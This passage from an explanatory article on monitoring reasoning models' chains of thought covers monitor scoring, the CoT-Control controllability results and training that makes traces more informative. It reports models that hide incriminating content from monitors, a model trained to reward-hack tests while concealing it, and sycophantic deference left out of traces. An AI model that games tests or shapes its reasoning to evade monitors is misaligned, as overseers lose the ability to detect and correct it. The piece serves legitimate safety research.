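- Process tests use problems with only a few valid routes to the solution. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
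- In outcome tests, the researchers can measure some property of the output independently, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

A monitor's score is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

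In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than seeing only the model's actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were also generally easier to monitor. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' argument, and differences between models don't explain it, because the researchers could set the same model to reason for more or less time. But longer text could also help by giving the monitor more to read, even if the extra text wasn't needed for the answer.

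The weakest results came from Scruples, a set of ethical judgments used to test whether a monitor could detect a model's deference to the user. A model can judge an everyday dispute without a long calculation, so it can side with the user without writing out any reasoning. The argument that difficult tasks require a model to reason in writing therefore offers the least protection here.

The team also tracked two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, much like faithfulness in Chen and colleagues' run. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not materially reduce monitorability, but warned that two runs could not rule out a decline at larger scales.

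Model size mattered too. The researchers pretrained models using amounts of computation that differed by up to a hundredfold, then trained them all by reinforcement learning on the same problems. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more computation to answer. A larger network can do more work per token, so it needs to write out less of its reasoning. The researchers trained each model only once, and one didn't fit the trend.

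Asking a model afterwards whether it had used a hint also helped the monitor, mainly when the monitor could read the model's new chain of thought as well as its reply. The chain of thought evidently revealed more about hint use than the reply did.

### How well models control their reasoning text

A trace is weaker evidence if the model can change its content at will. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure this ability indirectly. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters. Controllability is the share of traces that comply with the instruction.

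The frontier models of the time followed instructions about their written reasoning in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 36.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The same models followed instructions about their final output in 37.8% to 69.3% of cases, so they could usually understand what the researchers wanted. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its trace that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

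Controllability was higher in larger models but fell with longer reasoning. It also fell more than tenfold during the training of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math. This looked reassuring because it suggested that rewarding correct answers makes it harder for the model to manipulate its reasoning.

Later models did not follow this pattern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the figures from Astra's system card for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

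| Model | Share of traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Because the comparison holds length within a narrow range, shorter reasoning can't explain much of the increase. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking, because that figure is for traces of 10,000 characters, which are probably longer than the ones compared here.

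OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The number of flags can fall because a model misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more misbehaviour. Since monitorability also declined, the lower count alone is weaker evidence of improvement than it would otherwise be.

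On 10 November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. Large differences between the models studied may explain why this seems to contradict the March result. The March run trained one small base model only on mathematics, with a reward that did not depend on following instructions about its reasoning. The November study followed OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia. Such models train on much more varied tasks, and skill at following instructions about the answer could carry over to the reasoning.

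Length probably contributed to the March result as well. If a model has a 95% chance of following an instruction in each sentence, it complies throughout 36% of 20-sentence traces but only 0.6% of 100-sentence traces. Measured controllability can therefore fall sharply when reinforcement learning lengthens the traces, even if the model is no worse at following the instruction in each sentence. The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability depends on what the training rewards and on how researchers handle length, and neither study supports a general rule.

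The November study also measured how well models reason without writing anything. Base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately, did better at this, and so did models with certain changes in architecture. Korbak and colleagues' argument applies only to tasks that are too hard for the model to do without text, so it covers fewer tasks as base models improve.

In September, OpenAI had been confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's decline in monitorability, The Stack reported. Both statements can be true, because an architecture can help a model reason without text and still not be the reason Astra's traces became less informative. Astra also differed from its predecessor in its pretraining data and in how OpenAI graded its answers during reinforcement learning, so comparing the two models doesn't show which change caused the decline.

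OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding detection. A model can follow an instruction about lowercase letters without using that ability to conceal anything. Still, OpenAI sees the two trends together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. The system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a result consistent with this. In some tests, monitoring the chain of thought works less well on this model than on GPT-6 Astra.

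Controllability has not changed in the same way across all developers' models. Cheng notes that in October, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released before CoT-Control existed, still had more control over its chain of thought than any newer model. High controllability is therefore not unique to the latest models, and outsiders could not have noticed it before there was a test for it.

### Training for shorter or more informative reasoning

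Developers also train models to reason in fewer tokens, which saves computation. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of rewarding shorter traces. Faithfulness mostly fell, but a monitor reading only the trace could still usually detect when a change to the input had changed the answer. In one example, a trace became about 70% shorter and lost faithfulness but not monitorability.

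Faithfulness fell mainly because the final outputs became less consistent, not because information was missing. A trace that sometimes leads to one answer and sometimes to another can't fully explain either. The shortened traces acknowledged biasing influences about as often as before, so they still contained the information needed for monitoring. Faithfulness and monitorability can therefore differ in real training runs, as they do in the example of the professor's note.

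Anwar and colleagues tried to improve monitorability directly, by rewarding traces that are informative about the model's own output. For each problem x, the model writes n traces z₁ to z_n, each followed by an output o. The reward for trace i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k P(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the length of the output. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the other traces for the same problem. For example, suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the bracket equals log(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, the bracket is zero, because the trace reveals nothing about the output that the problem didn't already.

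This reward needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises large changes in which outputs follow a given trace, so that the words roughly keep their original meaning. However, the formula includes no check on whether the trace is true.

The researchers first tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which they had already trained to write shorter traces. A language-model judge scored how complete and readable the traces were, from 0 to 4. On GPQA-Diamond, the earlier training had lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. Training with the new method recovered 56.3% of this drop while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, which were not part of the training, it recovered only 23.6% of the drop.

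The judge's scores fell when reasoning was shorter, but monitorability mostly held up in the *Efficient Reasoning* study. Missing steps lower a trace's score for completeness, but a monitor that only needs to detect a bias can work without them.

A harder test used a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained to pass the visible tests of programming problems while concealing from a monitor that its code was wrong. They compared it before and after the new training:

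| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that only passed the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that were actually correct | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Share of hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. Much of the improvement came from different reasoning that led to correct code, and less from reasoning that disclosed the model's earlier hacks. When the researchers swapped reasoning traces between the old and new models, the traces accounted for most of the gain in correct programs. This is better than a model that cheats openly, but the experiment is harder to interpret as a test of monitoring because the model's behaviour changed along with its reasoning.

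The method also helped a model whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. On three safety benchmarks, the balanced accuracy of two monitors and a probe in telling safe from unsafe responses rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. In a separate post, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) also report that outputs became more consistent with the chain of thought across their settings.

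It is less clear whether the traces became more necessary. Anwar and colleagues sampled continuations from longer and longer portions of each trace and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before the new training, 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on GPQA-Diamond contained at least one such passage. Afterwards the figure was 43.4% or 45.5%, depending on the settings, and the uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely. In more than half the traces, no single passage had a detectable effect of that size, though many small steps could still add up to a large effect.
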